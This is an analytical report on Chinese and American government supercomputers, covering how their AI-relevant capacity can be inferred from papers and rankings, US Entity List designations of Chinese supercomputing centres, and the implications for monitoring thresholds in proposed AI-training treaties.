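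Other chips don't fit into either category. Tianhe-3, another Chinese exascale machine, uses a processor with 16 general-purpose cores and 1,536 accelerator cores, but *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026) groups it with CPU-based supercomputers. El Capitan's MI300A is also a hybrid, but AMD sells it for AI training, so the United States could hardly argue that it isn't an AI chip.

If a treaty covered only accelerators, the United States would have to declare El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, all of which use them. China could leave out OceanLight and LineShine, which have a combined rated capacity of about 17,000 H100-equivalents, and perhaps Tianhe-3, without hiding facilities or misreporting chips. American negotiators would be unlikely to accept those terms, especially if the agreement also stopped American companies from training large models.

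The asymmetry is limited, because an accelerator-only treaty would also cover a Chinese state machine with GPU-type accelerators, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes it as exascale. Its accelerators are about 14 times faster at 16 bits than at 64, so if "exascale" refers to its 64-bit speed, it must reach at least 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 16 bits, more than LineShine.

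The training limit also affects how much the loophole matters. At the speeds their users have reported, OceanLight and LineShine could each pass 10^25 FLOP in two and a half to four months, but would each need more than 20 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. A treaty with the strict limits proposed by Scher and colleagues or by Al Ramiah and colleagues would have to include these machines, while one that banned only runs above 10^27 FLOP could leave them out for now.

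Scher and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They write that there is no sharp distinction between AI chips and other advanced chips, and they define a covered cluster by its total computing capacity. Their agreement would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents whose chips could be set up to train or run AI. About 290 of OceanLight's processors, or 33 of LineShine's nodes, would exceed that threshold.

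The wording still leaves some room for dispute. The draft defines AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI, and adds that the term "may" include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. The register of clusters must list all the AI chips in them. China could accept that OceanLight is a covered cluster and still argue that it contains no AI chips to list. The training run by Ma and colleagues is good evidence against that argument, but it would be better for a treaty to require a list of every processor in a covered cluster.

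A definition based on capacity would also cover many machines that nobody bought for AI. Japan's Fugaku, which has only CPUs, is rated at 2.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, over a hundred times the monitoring limit proposed by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors would have to visit, or at least monitor, a large number of ordinary scientific computers. That is a drawback, though probably a smaller one than leaving an obvious gap between the two countries that matter most.

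Chip tracking has a similar gap. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to work because a few companies control the production of AI accelerators. TSMC in Taiwan does nearly all the advanced manufacturing, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators use. But The Next Platform reports that the Chinese company SMIC made OceanLight's processor with an older 14-nanometre process, and the processor uses ordinary memory. Tracking TSMC's output would therefore not help inspectors count these processors.

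### Why the TOP500 is a poor guide

The TOP500 ranks machines by their speed at solving a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. By that measure LineShine is about 21 per cent faster than El Capitan. In 16-bit arithmetic, El Capitan's rated speed is about four times LineShine's.

The order changes because some chips speed up more than others at lower precision. An LX2 processor is four times faster at 16 bits than at 64. An MI300A is eight times faster, even compared with its fastest 64-bit mode, because AMD gave it more circuitry for low-precision work.

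Measured results show the same reversal. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) also reports a mixed-precision benchmark, on which LineShine placed fourth at 7.92 × 10^18 FLOP/s, behind El Capitan at 16.7 × 10^18, Aurora at 11.6 × 10^18 and Frontier at 11.4 × 10^18. LineShine ran 3.6 times as fast on this benchmark as on the 64-bit one, El Capitan 9.2 times and CHIE-4, a machine owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, 24.4 times. No single conversion factor could therefore turn the 64-bit ranking into a ranking of AI capacity. The mixed-precision test is closer to AI work but still solves equations, so it can't replace a count of chips and their 16-bit ratings.

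The list is also incomplete. Xinhua reports that the November 2026 edition has 163 American systems and only 18 Chinese ones, and OceanLight isn't among them. Most large commercial AI clusters are missing too. Microsoft's Eagle, seventh in June, was the only machine from a big cloud company in the top ten.

### Compared with commercial data centres

Government machines are a small part of the world's AI computing. The Chinese news report *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Five American cloud companies controlled about 71 per cent of global AI capacity at the end of 2025. El Capitan is about 0.3 per cent of the 15 million, and all five machines in the table above together make up less than 0.5 per cent.

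El Capitan is also smaller than the largest commercial clusters, though an exact comparison is difficult because companies such as xAI don't publish their clusters' peak speeds. Tom's Hardware reports that xAI's clusters use hundreds of thousands of NVIDIA GPUs. A site with 200,000 GPUs, each only as fast as an H100, would have four and a half times El Capitan's capacity. It could reach 10^27 FLOP in about five months, while El Capitan would need 22 months.

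The gap is likely to grow. The combined speed of the TOP500 rose by only 4.4 per cent in the six months to November 2026, and 27 systems were new, the fewest in the list's history. Shilov (2026) reports in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* that AI data centres are taking the new hardware instead. 翁 reports that the AI capacity added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. The weapons laboratories are also buying faster machines, but nothing they have announced suggests growth at that rate.

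A treaty could reasonably ignore government machines if it aimed only to slow the largest commercial projects and set its limit at 10^27 FLOP. Ignoring them would be a mistake under a stricter agreement, because the commercial data centres would then be under inspection and their size would no longer help anyone who wanted to cheat. An uninspected El Capitan, at 44,000 H100-equivalents, would be about 2,750 times larger than the biggest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. It would also be as large as some of the secret facilities that inspectors would be looking for, since Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might be able to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

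## How do outsiders know about China's unlisted exascale machines?

OceanLight isn't on the TOP500, but outsiders know its specifications because Chinese scientists used the machine to compete for a prize and published the details. A second unlisted machine, Tianhe-3, became known at about the same time, but there is less evidence about it, and more of that evidence comes from unnamed sources. The two cases give some idea of how much a rival could learn about a government supercomputer that its owner had not declared.

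### How China's fastest machines dropped off the TOP500

China was open about its exascale plans at first. *Prototypes of Chinas Exascale Supercomputers Point to Some New Realities* (Feldman, 2018) described two prototypes that Chinese centres had just announced. The National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin displayed one, for Tianhe-3, at a public congress. The other was for a machine in the Sunway family, to which OceanLight belongs. The director of the centre that expected to house the full machine said it would be completed between mid-2020 and mid-2021. China later showed a third prototype, according to TOP500's *China reveals third exascale prototype*. Foreign governments therefore knew what to look for, and when, before China stopped publicising its plans.

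China seems to have stopped publicly listing its fastest supercomputers in 2019. Data Center Dynamics relayed a report that two Chinese systems provisionally entered that year's TOP500 but dropped out before publication. They ran at about 260 and 315 petaflops on Linpack, the 64-bit test that the TOP500 uses (a petaflop is 10^15 FLOP/s, a thousandth of an exaflop). Either would have led the list, since the top American machine reached 148.6 petaflops.

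Sources disagree on when China stopped submitting results to the TOP500. Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs* (2026) puts the last Linpack submission in 2019, while TechSpot (2026) dates the break to 2023. The earlier date fits the leading machines better, because OceanLight and Tianhe-3 were both running by late 2021 and neither appeared on the list.

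China has not given a public reason for leaving the machines unlisted that outsiders can confirm. The Next Platform asked supercomputing leaders at national laboratories in the United States, Japan and Europe, who found the silence baffling but attributed it to politics. One possible motive is fear of sanctions, since the United States restricted the institutions behind both machines in April 2021, a month after their Linpack runs. Another is that the American machine Frontier would soon have taken first place anyway. The April 2021 sanctions can't have started the practice if two systems had already dropped out in 2019, though earlier sanctions may have.

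### A prize, an anonymous source and a conference talk

The Gordon Bell Prize is a prestigious award for outstanding work in high-performance computing. Entrants state how fast their program ran, how they measured its speed, what numerical precision they used, and how much of the machine the program ran on. Outsiders can therefore learn much of what they want to know about the hardware from an entry, even if the machine's owner never submits a Linpack result.

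The first public information about OceanLight was technical. In August 2021, *Bridging the Gap between Deep Learning and Frustrated Quantum Spin System* described the new Sunway processor, which has six groups of cores, each with one managing core and 64 computing cores. In late October, The Next Platform reported that China had two exascale machines. Data Center Dynamics' *China may already have two exascale supercomputers* attributes that news to one anonymous source and places OceanLight at the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi.

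The Next Platform had heard about the results in April, off the record, from a contact at a Chinese facility. The contact was unhappy that the engineers would get no recognition abroad. The publication needed another six months to gather enough for a story.

*Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) won the prize. The team used the new Sunway machine to simulate random quantum circuits, the task on which Google had claimed in 2019 that its quantum processor beat any conventional computer. Their program sustained 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic and 4.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s in a mixture of 32-bit and 16-bit. They counted operations in two ways and reported the lower result. The other count, from the processor's own counters, was 10 to 20 per cent higher.

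In November 2021, David Kahaner, who founded the Asian Technology Information Program, gave a talk on Chinese machines at the annual supercomputing conference. According to Data Center Dynamics, he put OceanLight at 1.3 exaflops peak and 1.05 on Linpack, and Tianhe-3 at 1.7 and 1.3. He had heard the Tianhe-3 result only two days earlier. The trade publication HPCwire reported that several sources corroborated the main details, which is reassuring only if those sources did not all hear them from the same people.

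### Calculating OceanLight's speed

The calculation begins with the number of chips. Liu and colleagues ran their largest experiment on 107,520 nodes, each with one processor, and reported using 41,932,800 cores. Six groups of 65 cores make 390 per processor, so the two figures can be checked against each other:

107,520 × 390 = 41,932,800

The next step is the speed of one chip. The Next Platform took this from *BAGUALU*, the AI training paper by Ma and colleagues, which gives each processor a rating of 14.03 × 10^12 FLOP/s at either 64 or 32 bits. Multiplying the two gives the machine's peak speed:

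107,520 × 14.03 × 10^12 ≈ 1.51 × 10^18 FLOP/s

Outsiders could have calculated the machine's peak before *BAGUALU* appeared. In explaining how they divided up the work, Liu and colleagues mention that two core groups together have a peak of 4.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Each processor has three such pairs, so the peak is 14.1 × 10^12 FLOP/s per processor and 1.52 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the machine. The Next Platform admitted that it had overlooked the architectural details in the 2021 prize entries until it reread them because of *BAGUALU*.

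A paper can reveal a chip's rating even if it reports only how efficiently a program ran. In *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy*, a combustion program reached 438.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 98,304 nodes, which was 32.3 per cent of their peak. Working backwards:

438.9 × 10^15 ÷ 0.323 ÷ 98,304 ≈ 13.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip

This is about 1.5 per cent below the *BAGUALU* figure. The six managing cores are also about 1.5 per cent of the 390 cores, so the lower rating probably excludes them.

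The physical layout is more speculative. *PEPS++* (2018) reports that OceanLight's predecessor, Sunway TaihuLight, has 40 cabinets of 1,024 processors each. If OceanLight uses the same cabinets, 107,520 processors would fill exactly 105 of them, and this whole number mildly supports the assumption. An analyst could use the cabinet count to estimate how much floor space the machine needs and identify buildings that could hold it.

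The Next Platform guessed that the full machine has 163,840 nodes, assuming 160 cabinets. It also suggested 120 cabinets and acknowledged that both figures were hunches. Later papers don't support the higher guess. *Towards Exascale Computation for Turbomachinery Flows* (2023) gives the machine "over 100,000" chips, and the combustion paper's figure of 102,400 nodes would fill exactly 100 cabinets.

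Reading papers about a machine works better than predicting its design from its predecessor. In February 2021, before it knew of any results, The Next Platform predicted that TaihuLight's successor would have twice the computing elements per chip, vector units twice as wide, twice the cabinets and the same clock speed, giving about one exaflop. The actual chip had only 50 per cent more computing elements but apparently ran about 50 per cent faster, and the machine had 2.6 times the cabinets. The forecast was right about the general scale but a third too low, and it got only the wider vector units right in the design.

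### Errors and disagreements

Most published node counts for OceanLight fall between 107,136 and 107,520, a difference of less than half a per cent. One count in that range, 107,250, looks like a typing error for 107,520, since The Next Platform prints both in the same article.

Confusing one unit with another is much more dangerous. *PWDFT-SW* (2024) reports that an earlier project ran on "399,360 nodes" of the Sunway machine. That is exactly 1,024 times 390, so the figure is almost certainly the number of cores on 1,024 nodes. An analyst who took it literally would conclude that the machine had a peak of 5.6 exaflops, nearly four times the likely value. The press makes similar mistakes. TechNode's *China unveils GPU-free LineShine supercomputer with 2.45 million domestic CPU cores* (2026) repeats the 2.45 million figure in its text, but its figures for processors and cores per processor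 multiply to 12.45 million. Both errors are hard to catch without a second figure to check against.

The chip's name also varies. Most papers call it the SW26010P or SW26010-Pro, but *TensorMD* (2023) calls a processor with the same 390 cores the SW39000. A search for one name would miss papers that use another.

Kahaner's peak of 1.3 exaflops is harder to reconcile with the papers. At the per-chip rating in *BAGUALU*, it corresponds to about 92,700 chips, which suggests that his figure described only part of the machine or an earlier stage of construction. By early 2024, The Next Platform put OceanLight's peak at 1.5 exaflops and its Linpack speed at around 1.22. That is 81 per cent of peak, the same ratio as in Kahaner's figures of 1.05 and 1.3. The newer Linpack figure may therefore have been calculated by applying the old efficiency to the new peak, rather than measured.

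Some observers doubted the claims altogether. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers* questioned the Linpack results for both Chinese machines because one reportedly reached 1.05 exaflops at 64 bits on Linpack but only 1.2 exaflops at 32 bits in the quantum simulation, although most chips run twice as fast at 32 bits as at 64. It also described the reduced precision in the prize entry as a kind of cheating.

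The chip's rating answers the first point. OceanLight's processor is no faster at 32 bits than at 64, so 1.2 exaflops is about 80 per cent of the machine's peak, a very good result for a real application. A reader also commented under the article that the prize allows mixed precision and that programs normally run less efficiently than Linpack. Liu and colleagues described their method openly and gave the 32-bit speed separately. This doesn't prove that the Linpack runs took place, but the objection is weak given the chip's design.

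The machine's location matters most to an inspector, and the evidence on it is weak. The Next Platform places OceanLight in Wuxi, and several of Liu and colleagues worked at the supercomputing centre there, though they could have used the machine remotely. But Feldman reported in 2018 that the Sunway exascale machine would go to Jinan, and that a marine science laboratory in Qingdao had helped to develop the prototype. In an undated comment under a 2021 article in The Next Platform, a reader wrote that a Sunway machine with a Linpack speed of about 1.05 exaflops was in Qingdao. The reader called its chip the "390XX", which resembles the name in *TensorMD*, so the reader may have been familiar with the project.

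Wuxi and Qingdao are about 500 kilometres apart. The papers give the number of nodes used in a run, but this doesn't show whether there is one machine, in one city or the other, or a similar machine in each. If there are two, China's capacity of this type could be double the usual estimate.

### Tianhe-3

Estimates for Tianhe-3 vary much more than those for OceanLight. According to Data Center Dynamics, the estimate first rose because the October 2021 report described an incomplete machine, which its builders finished at the end of that month.

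| Date of estimate | Origin | Peak (exaflops) | Linpack (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | The Next Platform's anonymous source | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| November 2021 | Kahaner's talk | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Early 2024 | The Next Platform, from rumours and papers on the chip | 2.05 | 1.57 |

The 2024 estimate resembles the OceanLight calculation but is weaker. The Next Platform had papers about the MT-3000, a processor made by China's National University of Defense Technology, but none that gave the number of processors in the full machine. The Next Platform assumed an efficiency of about 75 per cent and concluded that 160,000 chips in 625 cabinets would produce the rumoured Linpack speed. Because the calculation started from that speed, its result necessarily agrees with the rumour.

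The chip rating in that estimate may also be wrong. The designers' summary gives the MT-3000 a speed of 11.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The Next Platform took this to be a Linpack result and therefore estimated a higher peak of 12.87 × 10^12. But the designers also built a 1,024-node prototype with a peak of nearly 12 petaflops, and 1,024 chips at the lower speed would total 11.88 petaflops, which suggests that 11.6 × 10^12 was the peak. In that case, 160,000 chips would have a peak of about 1.86 exaflops.

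The 2024 estimate may not describe Tianhe-3. The Next Platform treated Tianhe-3 as the same machine as Tianhe Xingyi, which the supercomputing centre in Guangzhou unveiled in December 2023. Several readers objected that these are separate machines and that Tianhe-3 is in the north. Press reports described Xingyi as twice as powerful as the older Tianhe-2A. That would put Xingyi at around 200 petaflops, a tenth of The Next Platform's estimate. The Next Platform suspected that the comparison had been mistranslated.

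Accounts of Kahaner's talk also differ on the site. Tom's Hardware places Tianhe-3 in Guangzhou, while FOSSlife's *Fugaku Retains Official #1 Spot on TOP500* places it in Tianjin. Tianjin seems more likely, since the centre there displayed the prototype in 2018 and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country* also links the project to the city. A treaty partner could reasonably conclude that a large Tianhe machine exists, but would have much less reason to trust any particular figure for its size.

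### The third machine and the disclosures of 2025 and 2026

Kahaner also described a third exascale machine, which the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen planned for 2022. It was meant to reach two exaflops with processors from Hygon, part of Sugon. Hygon's designs depended on a licence from the American company AMD. American sanctions threatened the supply of these processors, and Kahaner expected a delay.

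LineShine appeared at the same Shenzhen centre four years after that target. It reaches 2.198 exaflops on Linpack but uses a different processor, the LX2, and Dongarra dates the start of hardware development to 2023. The 2021 talk was therefore a good guide to a large machine's location and approximate speed, but not to its chips, which a tracking scheme would need to follow.

Papers hinted at LineShine before its unveiling. The combustion paper, from August 2025, mentions tuning its program for an "LS system" as well as for OceanLight and Japan's Fugaku. *Matrix-PIC* (2026), from January, reported experiments on an "LS pilot system" with two LX2 processors in each node, but said only that each processor had "over 256 cores". A careful reader could have learned that a new Chinese processor existed, but not how large a machine its owners were building.

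The details came in April 2026, when the Shenzhen centre unveiled the machine. That month, *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* gave the exact number of cores per chip, 304, and described the "full machine" as 20,480 nodes, each with a 64-bit peak of 120.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s. In June, LineShine entered the TOP500, so for once outsiders could compare an estimate from a paper with an official figure:

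- From the April paper: 20,480 × 120.6 × 10^12 ≈ 2.47 × 10^18 FLOP/s
- From TOP500: 2.736 × 10^18 FLOP/s

The paper's figures were about 10 per cent too low. The official core count of 13,789,440 implies 22,680 nodes at 608 cores each, and *CerebroSim* (2026) gave the same number in September. The centre may have added nodes after April, or scientists may never have had access to all the nodes. In June, *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (2026) still described 20,480 nodes as a full-scale allocation.

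A ten per cent error would be small in a ranking, but the missing 2,200 nodes have a 16-bit capacity of about 1,070 H100-equivalents. That is 67 times the capacity of the largest cluster that the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

The April paper also gives hardware details for the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, which may matter more for AI. The machine has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each, and each accelerator has a 16-bit peak of 470 × 10^12 FLOP/s:

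5,632 × 8 × 470 × 10^12 ≈ 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s

That is about 21,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice LineShine's capacity and almost half of El Capitan's. At 40 per cent of its rated speed, the machine would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 33 hours. Its speed is also twice the threshold at which Miotti and colleagues would impose a ban.

The April paper doesn't name the machine's site or chipmaker, but it says the software environment is compatible with ROCm, AMD's software for programming GPUs. This suggests the chips may be Hygon's, whose designs derive from AMD's. The machine's 64-bit peak of nearly 1.5 exaflops is enough for a place near the top of the TOP500, but LineShine was the only Chinese system in the top ten in 2026. China has therefore only partly returned to the list, and LineShine, the machine it chose to enter, is not its best one for AI.

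### The limits of inference from publications

Scientists have a strong incentive to publish because they want credit. Dongarra counted 14 submissions related to the Gordon Bell prizes that used LineShine in 2026, and six became finalists for the main prize or the climate prize. But scientists' employers can forbid them to publish. China withheld OceanLight's Linpack result but let scientists describe the machine in papers, which it could also have withheld. An agreement that penalized undeclared machines would give every state a new reason to withhold both.

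Papers that agree may not be independent evidence. Dongarra's account of LineShine and the April paper describe its chips and network in nearly identical sentences, so both probably draw on the centre's description. If that description were false, papers that relied on it would repeat the error and still appear to confirm one another. A measured speed is better evidence than a rated one. If Liu and colleagues reported their run honestly, OceanLight can perform at least 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second, whatever its rated speed.

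Such a result is a lower bound on the machine's size, because a program can't use more nodes than the machine has but may well use fewer. An inspector can use it to show that a state declared too little. It is less useful for confirming that a declaration is complete, since the unused part of the machine could be any size.

The evidence also comes late. OceanLight ran Linpack in March 2021, and the first press report came about seven months later. The machine could have performed roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP in that time at the training speed Ma and colleagues later recorded on it, about twenty times the limit in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. LineShine's size became public sooner, but only because its owners chose to announce it.

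Papers reveal even less about how a machine is used from day to day. Liu and colleagues needed 304 seconds for the part of their work that matched Google's experiment. That run shows what OceanLight can do, but not what other users did with it for the rest of the year. Scientists also choose problems they can discuss in public, so almost any machine would look civilian if judged by their papers.

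The most serious gap is machines whose users never publish. Tom's Hardware reports that Kahaner's presentation listed multiple Chinese systems of between 100 and 500 petaflops, and Data Center Dynamics reports that some machines of several hundred petaflops were already in secret production. If their chips resemble OceanLight's, even a 100-petaflop machine would have about 400 H100-equivalents, 25 times the monitoring limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A computer reserved for weapons design could be far larger and still never appear in the scientific literature. The number of machines that outsiders have found through publications doesn't show how many they have missed. To look for the rest, a rival would need other evidence, such as satellite images, power use or chip purchases.

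## Which Chinese supercomputing institutions does the US Entity List tie to weapons work?

A rival could also start with institutions and look for the computers they own. The US Commerce Department's Entity List, a public list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, includes China's nuclear weapons laboratory, its National University of Defense Technology and seven national supercomputing centres. The US states as fact that the laboratory develops nuclear weapons. In 2015 it said it believed that supercomputers at three of the centres were being used for nuclear weapons work. It has made only a general accusation of military or weapons support against the other four centres.

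### How a listing works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, publishes the Entity List, but an interagency committee decides who goes on it. Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members are the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. According to the bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), the committee can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one or change its entry. The Department of Energy, which owns the American weapons laboratories, could therefore block a Chinese laboratory's removal on its own.

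To list an organisation, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This is a much lower standard than proof of weapons work. Since October 2022, according to Steptoe's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022), the United States may also list an organisation because its government persistently blocks American checks on how buyers use exported goods.

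The committee doesn't have to publish the facts behind a listing or warn the organisation beforehand. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), officials argued that advance notice would give a target time to speed up its purchases or set up aliases. They also said that decisions to remove an entry draw on classified and law-enforcement information, as decisions to add one presumably do. A listed organisation can ask to be removed. The list can contain mistakes, which outsiders usually have no way of finding. The same 2015 notice removed a German entry, SATCO GmbH, after an unrelated company with that name complained and officials found that no such firm legally existed in Bremen.

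Once the United States lists an organisation, exporters need a licence to send it any item that American export rules cover. Officials review applications either case by case, under a presumption of denial, or under a stricter policy of denial. Exporters can always apply, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) pointed out in a release on a later rule. A listing doesn't oblige the Chinese organisation to disclose anything, and it gives American officials no right to visit.

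### The nuclear weapons laboratory

The Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), also known as the Ninth Academy, is China's counterpart to Livermore and Los Alamos. The United States listed it on 30 June 1997, less than five months after creating the Entity List. The entry in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1997) covers many institutes in or near Mianyang in Sichuan, including institutes of fluid physics and of explosives and chemical engineering. It also covers two bodies with computing in their names, the Southwest Computing Center near Mianyang and the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing.

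The 1997 notice gave no reason for listing CAEP. The Bureau of Export Administration's fact sheet *BXA Facts Entities* (1997) gave one reason for the whole batch, which included Russian, Indian, Pakistani and Israeli sites. Officials had determined that all were involved in developing weapons of mass destruction or the missiles to deliver them.

Supercomputers were already a concern. Odessey (1997) reported in *SITES IN 5 COUNTRIES IDENTIFIED WITH WEAPONS PROLIFERATION* that one of the Russian sites, the weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70, had boasted earlier that year about importing an American-made machine. Odessey, who wrote for the US government's information agency, also reported that the Clinton administration had argued internally for years before releasing the list. The State Department worried about relations with the countries involved, and intelligence agencies did not want to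 compromise their sources.

In a rule of 5 June 2020, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, the Bureau of Industry and Security described CAEP as responsible for "the research, development and testing of China's nuclear weapons". The Bureau moved CAEP from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial and added ten organisations that CAEP owns, operates or is directly affiliated with. One is the Beijing Computational Science Research Center, whose address is in a software park in the capital. Nothing in its name or location suggests a weapons laboratory, so an inspector who looked only for military compounds could easily overlook it.

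The officials gave no details of CAEP's computers in either notice, and none of the public accounts of OceanLight, Tianhe-3 or LineShine places a machine at CAEP. Outsiders therefore know least about the computing power of the Chinese institution with the clearest link to nuclear weapons. CAEP may rely on machines elsewhere, or it may have large ones of its own that don't appear in published papers.

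### The Tianhe machines

On 18 February 2015 the United States added the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the Entity List. Officials wrote that NUDT had used American processors and circuit boards to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers at these three centres. They said the machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities".

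This is the most specific accusation against any of the national centres, because it names the machines and the kind of work. But the notice doesn't identify which of the three centres did the work, how much of the machines' time it took, or who the users were. The word "believed" doesn't indicate how confident the officials were. The wording would fit either a few simulations for CAEP or a permanent weapons programme.

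Four years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) reworded the accusation as support for "nuclear explosive simulation and military simulation activities". The word "simulation" makes it clearer that the concern was the kind of calculation El Capitan performs. Officials also reported that NUDT had since bought goods under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, at four addresses not on the list. The United States had therefore tracked some purchases, but it took up to four years to publish the alias.

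The severity of the trade restriction does not reliably indicate the strength of the weapons claim. In 2015 the three centres received case-by-case review even though the US cited nuclear explosives, while the centres listed in 2021 received a presumption of denial on a much vaguer accusation.

### The companies and institutes behind the exascale programme

The next group, listed on 24 June 2019, consisted mostly of companies that build computers or design their chips. American officials identified NUDT, the computer maker Sugon, and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology as leaders of China's exascale programme. They listed Sugon and the Wuxi institute, along with three chip companies linked to Sugon.

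The bureau wrote that Sugon had publicly acknowledged various military uses and users of its computers, but it didn't cite the statements. It tied the Jiangnan institute to the military because a research institute of the General Staff of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) owns it. The bureau listed the chip companies, including Hygon, because Sugon owned stakes in them, and accused them only of posing a risk.

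These reasons help show who owns whom, and an outsider could check some of them, but they concern military computing in general. The 2019 notice mentions nuclear explosives only where it restates the accusation against NUDT.

### The seven entities of April 2021

On 8 April 2021 the United States added four more national centres to the Entity List, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and three chip organisations: Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center. The bureau's reason for listing all seven was that they had obtained American goods for activities that support China's military actors, its military modernisation "and/or its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs".

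Because of the "and/or", the sentence would be true of the Shenzhen centre even if its only military customer were a naval engineering institute that simulated ship hulls. An analyst therefore can't use it as evidence that any one of the four centres has done nuclear work. The notice also doesn't name any supercomputers.

The accompanying press release, the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), went a little further, describing all seven as involved in building supercomputers for military actors or weapons programmes. It also quoted the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, on why supercomputers matter for nuclear and hypersonic weapons, a general point that applies equally to the American laboratories.

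The listing had limited effect at first. Caixin's *U.S. Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Companies to Trade Blacklist* (2021) relayed a report that Phytium could still have TSMC make its chips in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) addressed this in October 2022 by extending the restrictions on 28 Chinese entities to more foreign-made goods. The 28 included all four entities listed in 2015, all five from 2019 and all seven from April 2021.

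The same rule restricted certain goods for any supercomputer in China, whoever owns it. After that, American officials had less need to list a new centre to keep chips away from it, so a newer centre's absence from the list is weak evidence that the United States considers it civilian.

### Additions from 2023 to 2026

More recent listings have concentrated on suppliers. The United States listed Inspur Group, a large server maker, in 2023. Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Chinese entities to export restrictions list, including Inspur units* (2025) reports that chip companies then struggled to work out whether they also had to stop supplying its subsidiaries. On 25 March 2025 the United States announced 80 additions from several countries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025),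 12 of them were added for work on advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for users close to China's military industry.

Six of the additions were Inspur subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) wrote in the formal notice that these subsidiaries contribute directly to Inspur's development of supercomputers "for military end use". It listed Nettrix, Henan Dingxin and two Suma companies for helping to develop exascale machines. In its stated reasons, the bureau did not name those machines or accuse the companies of nuclear work.

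Further additions to the list took effect on 12 September 2025. They included two makers of high-performance chips and two firms that write engineering software for military customers, but no supercomputing centre (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List*, 2025).

The government has also tried to close the gap that the Inspur case exposed. A September 2025 rule extended the controls to affiliates of listed organisations, but the government suspended it that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. For now, a listed Chinese institution can still have subsidiaries that the list doesn't cover.

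Diplomacy still influences the list, as it did in 1997. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that an interagency panel had approved more than 100 Chinese additions, including the AI company DeepSeek, but that the Trump administration had held off adding them to avoid friction with Beijing. The public list can therefore omit many organisations that American officials think belong on it.

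### Civil centres with military customers

The seven national centres look more like public research services than weapons laboratories. Caixin describes the four that the United States listed in 2021 as nonprofit public institutions. The American notices also list the Guangzhou centre at Sun Yat-sen University and give two addresses for the Zhengzhou centre at Zhengzhou University, one of them a room in the Institute of Drug Research. They give the Shenzhen centre the alias Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, which suggests that it sells computing time to businesses as well as scientists.

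The civilian papers from these machines don't contradict the American accusations, since a centre can serve both universities and missile designers. The notices contain no figures for how a centre divides its time.

Chinese military units seek computing power from outside suppliers. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick examined thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the PLA had published over three years. In July 2024, one PLA unit asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer cluster from a supplier able to provide NVIDIA V100 or A100 chips. A core hour is one processor core working for one hour, so a cluster with 10,000 cores would need about six weeks to supply that much, while OceanLight, which has nearly 42 million much simpler cores, could supply it in under 15 minutes.

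McFaul and Bresnick don't identify who won the contract, if anyone did, so the request isn't evidence against any particular centre. But it shows that a military customer can need only a tiny share of a large supercomputer's annual capacity. An inspector who saw only monthly totals would have little chance of noticing such use.

They also found that a PLA laboratory had asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025. The draft by Scher and colleagues would not require monitoring of a cluster that size, so some military AI work would escape inspection whatever the parties decided about the national centres.

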